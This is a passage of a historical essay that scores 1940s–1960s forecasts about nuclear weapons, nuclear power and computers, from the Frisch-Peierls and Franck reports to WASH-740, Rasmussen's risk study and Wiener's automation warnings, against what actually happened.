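The first of these inventories was the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), in which two refugee physicists in Birmingham explained to the British government how a bomb could work. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above a certain "critical size", the reaction keeps growing. Frisch and Peierls estimated that size at about a pound of uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium.

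Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was about a hundred times too low, since a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs roughly 50 kilograms, but they had warned that the critical size was the one uncertain part of their case. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the French physicist Francis Perrin had published an estimate of 44 tons in 1939, nearly a thousand times too high.

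If a pound had been enough, as the memorandum estimated, dozens of countries could have afforded a bomb. Producing the amount actually needed takes an enormous factory, which is one reason so few countries have built a bomb. The low estimate also made the project look practical. In 1941 the British committee that followed up the memorandum thought a plant producing ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. If officials had known the real cost in 1940, they might have waited until after the war.

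Frisch and Peierls did better on the social consequences. They wrote that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and that the best reply to a German bomb was to threaten retaliation with another. Both count as foreseen, because although Switzerland later built shelter places for nearly its whole population, the nuclear powers relied mainly on the threat of retaliation, which strategists call deterrence. Frisch and Peierls also expected weaker doses of radiation to cause delayed harm, and within a few years leukaemia rates rose among survivors of the bombings in Japan.

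They only partly foresaw the effects of radioactivity. They expected the wind to carry it far enough to kill people several miles away, and they expected anyone who entered the bombed area in the following days to die. At Hiroshima and Nagasaki the bombs exploded high in the air, most of the radioactive debris rose with the cloud, and most people who went into the ruins to look for relatives survived. Explosions near the ground, however, spread radioactivity much farther than several miles.

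Physicists' most influential warning was that it was quite conceivable Germany was developing the bomb. This was a false alarm. Germany did have a programme, but its army had given up on an all-out effort by 1942, before Allied saboteurs destroyed the programme's supplies in Norway. Fear of Germany was nevertheless the main reason American scientists pressed for a bomb. The fear was reasonable given what they knew, and acting on it probably produced nuclear weapons years earlier than peacetime research would have.

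### The Jeffries Report

By 1944 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed reactors for the American bomb project, had solved its main problems, and its scientists began to discuss the postwar world. In November a committee chaired by Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, submitted a "Prospectus on Nucleonics". The committee coined "nucleonics", by analogy with electronics, for everything people might do with the atomic nucleus.

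Much of the prospectus was about the coming industry. According to Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, the committee expected the government to keep funding research generously after the war, and the wartime partnership to split into three parts: universities and special laboratories, military work, and an independent industry. The first two formed almost at once. The Chicago laboratory became Argonne National Laboratory, where managers had to balance pure research against applied work, much as the committee had anticipated.

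The committee's main domestic worry was that companies would use their wartime role to gain private monopolies. No such monopoly arose in the 1940s, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government ownership of nuclear material and the plants that made it. There isn't enough evidence to credit the committee's warning with prompting the law, since its report was secret and Congress had its own reasons for public control, including protecting military secrets.

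The committee also wanted an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill for something similar the same year.

Historians have paid less attention to the Jeffries Report than to the Franck Report, which came from the same laboratory seven months later. In 1965, Alice Kimball Smith published the Franck Report in full but only four of the Jeffries Report's seven sections. Eilbert points out that the university's archivists put the most work into the papers that researchers ask for, which then attract more researchers. The Franck Report's fame is partly due to this kind of selection, so it would be a mistake to treat its accuracy as typical of the period.

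### The Franck Report, claim by claim

In June 1945 a committee of seven Chicago scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, advised the Secretary of War against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, chiefly because of what they expected to happen after the war (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). The table gives scores for their main claims.

| Claim | What came | Verdict |
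|---|---|---|
| Secrecy cannot prevent a nuclear arms race | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Foreseen |
| Control of uranium ore cannot prevent it either | America and Britain held most of the known ore, which only slowed the Soviets | Foreseen |
| Other nations need three or four years to overcome the American lead | The Soviet test came after four years | Foreseen |
| They need eight to ten years to draw even | The Soviets had a true hydrogen bomb by 1955, but far fewer weapons | Partly foreseen |
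| Distrust will be the obstacle to an agreement on control | Talks on the American Baruch Plan of 1946 failed | Foreseen |
| Surprise use against Japan will cost America the world's trust | Soviet distrust grew, but it had many causes, and allies stayed loyal | Partly foreseen |
| The attacker has such an advantage that a rival may strike first | Both sides feared this in the 1950s, but neither struck | Partly foreseen |
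| An enemy may plant bombs in American cities in advance | No such bomb has come to light | False alarm |
| Without an agreement, America must scatter its cities and industry | It did not, and no attack came | False alarm |
| A bomb may equal 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years | One did in five weeks | Partly foreseen |

Eight of the ten claims came true in some form, four of them much as Franck's committee described. The American planners of 1937 scored about as well, but mostly by extending existing trends, while the committee was describing a contest between states over a weapon nobody had yet tested.

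The claim about bombs in cities came largely from Leo Szilard, a committee member who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In a March 1945 memo to Roosevelt, he had written that the long American coastline would let an enemy smuggle bombs ashore and move them by truck. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, called this memo "remarkably prescient" and thought Szilard had foreseen the predicament of her own time. She was writing soon after the attacks of September 2001, when many people expected nuclear terrorism. No such attack has happened in the more than eighty years since the memo, and continued fear of one does not make Szilard's forecast correct.

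### The arithmetic of 20 kilotons

Franck and colleagues imagined a future bomb with 20 kilograms of explosive material, of which 6%, or 1.2 kilograms, would split before the bomb blew itself apart. Each kilogram that splits releases about as much energy as 17 kilotons (17,000 tons) of TNT, so the bomb would yield about 20 kilotons.

The Chicago scientists' calculation is correct, but they expected such a bomb "ten years hence". The first nuclear test, Trinity, yielded about 21 kilotons on July 16, 1945, five weeks after the date on their report. It used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which made it roughly three times as efficient as the bomb they had forecast for 1955. The army had compartmentalized the project for secrecy, so the Chicago scientists probably knew little about the final bomb design at Los Alamos.

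This technical mistake affected the committee's political advice. Because it expected the first bombs to be small and inefficient, the committee doubted that dropping them would make Japan surrender. Japan announced its surrender six days after the second bomb, though historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed, since the Soviet Union had also just entered the war against Japan.

They estimated the damage well, expecting a 20-kiloton bomb to destroy about three square miles of a city. The Hiroshima bomb, though smaller, destroyed more than four, and the Nagasaki bomb destroyed about two, partly because hills protected some districts.

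The case for scattering the cities rested on the committee's estimate that an enemy with ten tons of nuclear explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. If Americans spread out until no area that size held a vital share of people and industry, an attack would not be worth making. Franck and colleagues put the country's area at six million square miles. The true figure is under four million, but that still leaves plenty of room.

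The hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb sets off the fusion of light atoms, ruined the plan to disperse cities. Franck and colleagues did not mention it, although physicists on the bomb project had been discussing it since 1942. The largest American test, in 1954, released 15 megatons, or 750 times as much energy as the 20-kiloton bomb. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the energy, so this bomb could destroy about 80 times as much, or some 250 square miles. Two of them would cover the area that the committee had expected to require ten tons of explosive. The committee had said that dispersal would help only while bombs remained scarce, and they stopped being scarce within a decade. A government that took the advice would have spent those years rebuilding its cities to a plan that no longer protected them.

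### Guessing the date of the Soviet bomb

The first Soviet test took place on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity. Franck's committee had said three or four years, and so had Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, in a memorandum of September 1944. Most later estimates were worse. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected many of them, including these:

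| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Estimate | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in secret | 1960–1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
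| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, wartime director of the Chicago laboratory | 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps over 20 | 1952–1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–1953 |

Only Vandenberg guessed too early, and within months he had changed his estimate to at most five years. The forecasts did not improve as the Soviet test approached. Eleven months beforehand, the CIA thought it was probably almost five years away. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have the bomb "for a long time to come", a prediction he later admitted was "a bad guess".

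People with more secret information tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Groves knew that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and as an engineer he understood how hard it was to build the factories. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, since uranium and industry slowed the Soviets most. But Groves underestimated Stalin, who could take resources from a hungry population and strip factories from occupied Europe. The physicists paid more attention to the science, which the Soviets had mastered.

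Gordin also found that forecasters rarely specified what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing one weapon or owning enough to fight a war. Many agreed on "five years" but meant different things by it, and they often repeated the same figure years later.

The Franck committee's estimate that the Soviets would need three or four years to build a bomb counts as foreseen, but some of its accuracy was luck. The members had good reasons for the estimate, since they knew that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and expected uranium to turn up somewhere in so large a country. But they didn't mention spies, whose reports probably saved the Soviets one or two years, according to Ord. Without that help the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, and Bethe and Seitz would have looked like the better forecasters. Szilard,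 a member of the committee, had raised his own estimate from three or four years in June to six in October.

### Brodie and the threat of retaliation

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, started from much the same facts as Franck's committee and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), he argued that a handful of bombs could destroy any city and that no defence would stop all of them. A country that could already destroy its rival's cities would therefore gain little safety from having more bombs than its rival. If the victim of an attack could reply in kind, nobody would gain from attacking. Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of America's armed forces from then on "must be to avert" wars.

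Franck and colleagues had considered and rejected this kind of safety. They thought a rival who feared falling behind might strike suddenly, before the balance got worse. They also doubted that retaliating American aircraft could do enough damage to an enemy spread over a vast territory.

The disagreement was about whether a country's bombs would survive a surprise attack. Brodie recognized this problem and wanted the United States to make protecting its retaliatory force the first priority. In the 1950s, American bombers were based at a few airfields, and strategists worried that one raid could destroy most of them. The danger eased after November 1960, when the first American submarine armed with nuclear missiles went on patrol. An enemy could not find all such submarines at once, so a first strike could no longer prevent retaliation.

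Brodie foresaw deterrence and its central condition, that a country must be able to retaliate after being attacked, in a book sold to the public. He also expected other powers to be able to produce bombs in quantity within five to ten years, and the Soviet Union did so. He did not foresee the missile submarine, which later met his condition. Air force planners expected in 1945 that pilotless craft would carry explosives for thousands of miles, but the inventories of these years did not work out how missiles hidden at sea would make retaliation secure.

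### Fallout, pulses and smoke

The early lists were weakest on effects that reached beyond the target. Franck and colleagues never mentioned radiation as an effect of the bomb, even though Frisch and Peierls had described it five years earlier. Compton's 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee* had put radioactive materials, used as weapons in their own right, first among the military uses of fission. The members of Franck's committee worked with radioactive materials every day, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. Perhaps they assumed, as many wartime physicists did, that the blast would kill anyone close enough to receive a fatal dose of radiation.

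The United States got an early warning about radioactive contamination in July 1946, when an underwater test at Bikini Atoll drenched a fleet of empty ships in radioactive water. The navy could not clean most of them. Frisch and Peierls had suggested in 1940 that a bomb used as a depth charge near a naval base would kill many civilians through flooding and radiation.

The full scale of the fallout problem became clear only on March 1, 1954, when a 15-megaton test at Bikini sucked up pulverised coral that came down as radioactive dust over thousands of square miles. The dust sickened islanders about 100 miles away and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Later tests spread smaller amounts around the world, and scientists found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. None of the 1940s documents listed the harm that governments would do by testing bombs in peacetime. Franck's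 committee missed fallout from tests, while Frisch and Peierls partly foresaw it, predicting the mechanism but not the scale or the peacetime setting.

In July 1962, an American nuclear test about 250 miles above the Pacific produced a stronger electromagnetic pulse than physicists had expected, putting out streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away. When a bomb explodes above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and they emit a burst of radio energy that can drive strong currents through wires. People writing about nuclear weapons in 1945 can hardly be blamed for missing this, since few of the electronic systems that a pulse would damage existed then.

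Nuclear winter took longest to discover. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for months and ruin harvests far from the war. Scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would be. Physicists on the bomb project had considered whether the explosion could cause a global catastrophe directly, by igniting the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. The smoke was harder to think of because it comes from the fires the bomb starts.

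The early authors missed the danger of nuclear winter, but the verdict "missed" applies to events that occurred, and nuclear winter has not. The omission still affected their reasoning. Franck and colleagues believed that Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack because their people were spread out. If smoke from burning cities destroyed the harvest, spreading out would not save them, and even a successful attacker might starve.

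The lists also left out accidental war. Frisch, Peierls, Franck and Brodie all thought about deliberate attacks by governments. But deterrence encouraged both sides to keep weapons ready for quick use, so a faulty warning could lead to a war that neither wanted. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

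### Were the fears false alarms?

The two largest fears of the 1940s have so far not come true. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and far fewer countries have one than many people expected. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1946, Bethe and Seitz named Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland among the countries that might build a bomb, but none of the three did.

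The political scientist John Mueller thinks most of the alarm about nuclear weapons was mistaken. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he argues that they hardly affected the course of the Cold War. In his view, deterrence was largely unnecessary because the United States and the Soviet Union had just fought a terrible war, did not want another, and were fairly content with what they had. Mueller also thinks that most governments see the bomb as an expensive burden and need little persuading to go without it. He quotes confident warnings that proved wrong, such as the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow's claim in 1960 that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years.

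Mueller is equally sceptical that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack. He lists about twenty obstacles that a group would have to overcome, from getting the material to delivering the bomb. If it had an even chance at each, its chance of overcoming all twenty would be about one in a million (0.5^20). This calculation treats the obstacles as independent, but a group rich and skilled enough to pass the first ten would probably do better than even on the rest. Mueller's general point still holds, however, and it supports the verdict that the fear of bombs hidden in cities was a false alarm.

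His critics reply that effort and luck explain much of the outcome. The evidence for effort is strongest on the spread of the bomb. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for weapons of their own. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and accepted inspections. Records from the time show that governments made these efforts because they feared nuclear weapons would spread. The fear of rapid proliferation therefore looks at least partly like a self-defeating forecast, though the cost of a bomb and a lack of interest must have restrained many countries too.

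Luck matters more in judging the fear of nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American sailors dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to arm the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Mueller can answer that people keep finding ways out of such crises because they want to avoid war. That may be true of Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both looked hard for a compromise, but any decision to use the torpedo would have been made by the officers on the submarine.

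The long peace alone cannot settle the argument. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the probability of getting through eighty years without one would be 0.95⁸⁰, or under 2%, so the record is good evidence against a danger that large and even stronger evidence against Snow's certainty. At 1% a year, however, the probability of eighty peaceful years is about 45%, so the actual outcome is unsurprising. A constant 1% risk would still make a nuclear war more likely than not within seventy years.

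## Civilian nuclear power after Atoms for Peace

In 1940, while Frisch and Peierls were secretly explaining the atomic bomb to the British government, R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, was telling Americans that uranium would soon heat and power their homes. He also predicted cars driven by a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter, and family rockets for most journeys. Brown and Duguid recount in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) that he expected cities, nations and social classes to disappear. The only danger they report him naming was that uranium might reach "eccentrics and criminals".

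Scientists on the bomb project had ruled out the nuclear car by October 1944. Their secret *Piles of the Future Review* (1944) reported that even a small reactor, then called a "pile", needed about 100 tons of shielding to protect people nearby. It suggested using reactors in submarines and at remote bases instead, and the first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. The scientists thought the chief obstacle to nuclear power was that nobody had ordered a plant.

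### Promises of cheap power

President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity in countries short of power. The United States also made agreements with individual countries. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) reported that 36 of these were in force by June 1957, and that American companies had installed or planned 27 reactors abroad. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

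Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in September 1954 that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He said he was speaking for himself and not for the government. Defenders later argued that he meant fusion, not fission, because the commission was studying fusion in secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* finds no evidence for this in his papers. Days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he repeated the prediction. When he discussed fusion openly in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

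Electricity companies disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium cost nothing, customers would still pay for the power station and the wires.

In 1956 a panel chaired by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney gave Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a more careful forecast. According to Time's *The Nuclear Revolution*, the panel thought nuclear power could compete on cost by 1965 and might reach 135 million kilowatts by 1980, or 20% of American capacity. Actual nuclear capacity in 1980 was about 52 million kilowatts, or 9%. The panel was right to dismiss the atomic car, which it thought would weigh 100,000 pounds.

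### Building the worst case

Power companies wanted protection against the cost of a major accident. Insurers offered about $60 million per plant, four times as much as they had ever offered another industry, but nobody knew whether that would be enough. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, by the historians Mazuzan and Walker, describes how Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive, asked the commission for a thorough study. In March 1957, engineers at Brookhaven National Laboratory finished the study, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, which most people called WASH-740.

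The Brookhaven team imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a major city. The reactor had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. The team assumed three accidents of increasing severity. In the first, the fission products left the core but stayed inside the containment building. In the second, the gases escaped, along with the iodine and 1% of the strontium. In the third, half of all the fission products escaped. For the second and third accidents, the team calculated where the radioactive cloud would go by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain, for two particle sizes.

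Depending largely on the weather, the worst accident could kill up to 3,400 people or none, injure up to 43,000 or none, and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in damage. The team warned that the harm could exceed even the upper figures.

The likelihood of such an accident was much harder to estimate. Some experts refused to guess. Others put the chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, though the team said these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". At the most pessimistic figure, 100 reactors would average one such accident every thousand years. If each accident killed 3,000 people, that would average three deaths a year. This was about one in 50 million Americans each year, compared with about one in 5,000 killed in car accidents.

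### The Price-Anderson Act

WASH-740 helped pass a law that Congress had already drafted. In 1956 Anderson and Representative Melvin Price had proposed that the government cover up to $500 million of damage beyond what private insurance covered. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested that figure because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion. The bill stalled that year because of a dispute over another bill.

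The new study strengthened the case for government cover but weakened the case for the limit, since the $560 million total was only 8% of the worst-case damage. Representative Chet Holifield made this argument and cast the committee's only vote against the bill. But General Electric told the committee that it would stop work on a large plant in Illinois if the bill failed, and Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on September 2, 1957. The available pool has since grown to more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

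Brookhaven's warning led to action, but mostly on who would pay for an accident. Anderson did add some safety measures to the Price-Anderson Act. It made the reactor safety committee permanent, opened the committee's reports to the public and required public hearings on each reactor. Opponents later used these hearings to challenge licences.

### From the worst accident to the likely ones

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, expecting better results, but they were worse because reactors had become larger and held more fission products. The commission did not publish the update until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that the commission wanted a new study to supersede both earlier ones. It hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely accidents were as well as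 how bad they could be.

Rasmussen's team used fault trees, in which an analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of cooling water, and works backwards through every combination of broken valves, pumps and power supplies that could cause it. The analyst then combines the failure rates of the parts to calculate the chance of the whole failure. The team published a draft in 1974 and the final study, WASH-1400, in 1975. The worst-case figures in the table come from the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* and, for the WASH-1400 casualties, from *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, a page by a campaign group, the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility.

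| Study | Early deaths | Injuries or radiation sickness | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 (1957) | 3,400 | 43,000 | $7 billion |
| Update (1965) | 45,000 | 100,000 | $17 billion |
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 3,300 | 45,000 | $14 billion |

The commission's leaders expected Rasmussen to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. His draft put the chance at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. The main dangers were small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several safety systems at once, rather than the sudden, huge failures designers had concentrated on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety regulation in 1975, emphasised the more comforting result that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people. Critics objected to comparing well-measured risks with such uncertain ones, and the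 new commission partly withdrew its support in January 1979.

About ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A control-room light led the operators to think the valve had closed, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and researchers have found no clear evidence of deaths from the radiation. Rasmussen's team had considered this kind of accident likely.

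The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate of one meltdown per 17,000 reactor-years implies about 1.2 meltdowns in that time, while the experts' older estimate of one per million implies 0.02. Cores have melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted. Rasmussen's estimate was much closer than the older one, though this is a rough test because Chernobyl had a very different design from the American reactors he studied.

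### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl resembled WASH-740's worst case in several ways. Radioactive material spread over much of Europe. Radioactive iodine, which the Brookhaven team had singled out as especially dangerous, caused thousands of thyroid cancers among people exposed as children. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of cancers caused by the accident, though other estimates are higher.

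The operators at Chernobyl had disabled safety systems for a test, in a reactor whose dangerous flaws their superiors had not fully explained to them. WASH-740 warned that years without accidents could make people complacent, but it did not work out how operators might cause a disaster. Rasmussen's team did foresee operator error as a main cause.

At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators, so a single cause disabled several backups. Radiation has caused few if any deaths among the public, and the Japanese government has attributed one worker's death to it. The evacuation was far more deadly. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and dozens of hospital patients and nursing-home residents died during the move or soon after. Officials in Fukushima have attributed over 2,300 deaths, mostly among old people, to the hardships that followed the disaster. Some of those deaths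 would have followed the earthquake and tsunami anyway, but the evacuation clearly did more harm than radiation. Radiation did less harm partly because the evacuation reduced people's exposure, though many researchers think that fewer people should have moved, or that they should have moved more slowly.

WASH-740 missed this harm. In its mildest accident, the public's only losses were evacuation and lost use of land, both counted in dollars. It also underestimated the financial cost. Its worst-case estimate of $7 billion would be about $80 billion today, while Japan expects Fukushima to cost more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. A major accident therefore counts as partly foreseen, because WASH-740 got the mechanism of harm right but its worst case had too many quick deaths and too little damage.

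### Waste and the salt mines

Reactor waste stays dangerous for centuries, and some of it for far longer. In the National Academy of Sciences' *The Disposal of Radioactive Waste on Land* (1957), geologists led by Harry Hess advised the commission that salt deposits were the most promising place to put it. A thick old deposit must have stayed dry, because otherwise the salt would have dissolved, and cracks in salt close by themselves. The geologists also warned that cavities might collapse, that heat from the waste could weaken the walls, and that transport would be difficult. They wanted no doubt about safety before disposal began.

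Other experts were more confident. Mazuzan and Walker quote a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who told Congress in 1959 that disposal in salt could be ready in two or three years. A commission official expected alternatives to storage tanks within ten years. The commission's staff wrote in 1956 that waste would cause trouble over "cost and public relations" as reactors moved closer to cities. The trouble began in the summer of 1959, when Texans opposed dumping low-level waste in the Gulf of Mexico and residents of New Britain, Connecticut, fought a plan to store it in their town.

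In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission chose an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, as a site for radioactive waste. State geologists found that oil and gas wells had pierced the salt, and that water pumped into a neighbouring mine had disappeared. The commission gave up the site in 1972. Congress later promised that the government would start taking used fuel from power companies by 1998. It chose Yucca Mountain, a volcanic rock site in Nevada, to hold the waste. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration stopped work on it in 2010.

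In 2026 the United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power stations, and more than 90,000 tons of it remain in storage, mostly at the stations themselves. The country does have a salt repository in New Mexico, which has taken plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work since 1999. Finland is furthest ahead with spent fuel and has dug a repository more than 400 metres down in granite at Onkalo, in a municipality that agreed to host it.

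Experts in the 1950s partly foresaw the waste problem. They knew it needed a permanent solution but were wrong by decades about when one would come. The commission's staff fully foresaw the public resistance.

### India's test

In 1946, American officials working on international control warned that peaceful and military nuclear work overlapped heavily. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected to Atoms for Peace on similar grounds in 1954, pointing out that power reactors also produce material for bombs.

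On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied its heavy water, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India called the test a peaceful explosion. The use of civilian nuclear technology to make a bomb counts as foreseen, although Langer had worried about criminals rather than governments, the plutonium did not come from a power station, and most nuclear states made their bomb material in dedicated military plants.

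### Costs and opposition

Early forecasters expected nuclear plants to get cheaper with experience. This seemed right in the mid-1960s, when manufacturers sold plants at low fixed prices, but the manufacturers lost a lot of money on those contracts. American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates. Utilities ordered much larger designs before the smaller ones had run for long, and then had to change half-built plants as safety rules tightened. High interest rates made every delay expensive. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors.

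McKinney's panel did not foresee the rising cost of building reactors. The rise was not inevitable, since reported costs stayed steady or fell in South Korea, which kept building similar designs. But the problem returned in the United States when companies started building again. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, expected to cost about $14 billion, cost more than $30 billion and started up seven years late, in 2023 and 2024.

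The commission's staff only partly foresaw opposition to the plants themselves. They expected local complaints that officials could calm with explanations, but not a national movement that could keep a finished plant from operating. On Long Island, a company spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham reactor, but the county refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed in 1989 without entering commercial service.

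### Why engineers foresaw the accident better than the bill

Engineers could calculate the radiation from a reactor's design, but the plant's final cost also depended on later decisions by regulators, courts, banks and customers. Accidents changed those decisions. The one at Three Mile Island harmed few people, if any, but led to stricter rules that raised costs at plants across the country.

Congress had also asked only for a damage estimate for an insurance bill, so the Brookhaven team had no reason to study whether frail patients would survive an evacuation or what a plant would cost if the rules changed during construction. The Atomic Energy Commission had little incentive to raise these questions, since its job included promoting reactors. Wellock reports that when the commission debated Rasmussen's study in 1973, Ramey, by then a commissioner, said he would oppose the study if it showed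 even one death.

Brown and Duguid argue that technological forecasters overlook social forces, such as local protest and the interests of coal and gas producers. The criticism is fair to Langer, but others noticed some of these forces. Electricity companies understood why free fuel would not make power free, and the commission's staff expected trouble over waste. The commission's leaders had access to this knowledge but gave it much less attention than they gave reactor design.

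### Reactors in demand again

Governments and technology companies again want more reactors, for low-carbon power and for data centres. In December 2023 more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In January 2026 the company that ran the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another plant, its first restart since the disaster.

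Many of the new plans rely on small reactors, which developers hope to build in factories, using repetition to lower costs. The US nuclear industry had the same hope in the 1970s, and costs did not fall, though factories may keep designs more uniform than building sites did. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to help a young industry through its first ten years, and in 2024 extended it to 2065.

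## Computers in the 1950s and 1960s

Manufacturers delivered the first commercial computers in 1951. The machines filled whole rooms, and for the next twenty years nearly all of them belonged to governments, universities and large companies. People who wrote about the effects of computers on society mainly feared that the machines would take over people's work and destroy their privacy.

### The factory without employees

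The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about job losses before there was a computer industry. He refused a large corporation's request for advice on automatic controls, and in August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, to explain what he had declined to tell the company (Wiener, 1949).

Wiener had in mind a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from instruments, calculate what to do, and turn shafts that moved the equipment. Sensors would report the position of the shafts so the computer could correct its errors. He expected this to produce "the factory without employees". He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or in as little as two if a war forced industry to replace workers who had been called up. He offered to support the union whether it chose to suppress the machines or to help build them and keep the profits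 for workers.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener wrote that unemployment caused by automation would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He approached the unions, and Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, was interested. But according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, this never led to the planning Wiener thought necessary.

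The Korean War began ten months after the letter. The United States called up far fewer people for it than for the Second World War, so it is a weak test of the two-year forecast, but unemployment fell to 2.9% in 1953. The longer period in Wiener's forecast ended in 1969, when unemployment averaged 3.5%. More than a million factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, but most people who lost jobs in those years could find others.

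Mass unemployment was therefore a false alarm, although Wiener described the machine itself very well. His design needed a small, cheap computer, which nobody could buy until 1971, when the microprocessor (a computer's central processor on a single chip) went on sale.

### Middle managers

In 1958 two business-school professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*. They expected computers to give top managers a direct view of the whole company. Large firms would then centralise decisions again, and much of middle managers' work would become routine, with lower status and pay.

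Other writers went further and expected middle managers to disappear by 1980. Drucker wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that few predictions had failed as quickly as this one, because middle management began to boom just as people were predicting its disappearance, and the boom lasted twenty years.

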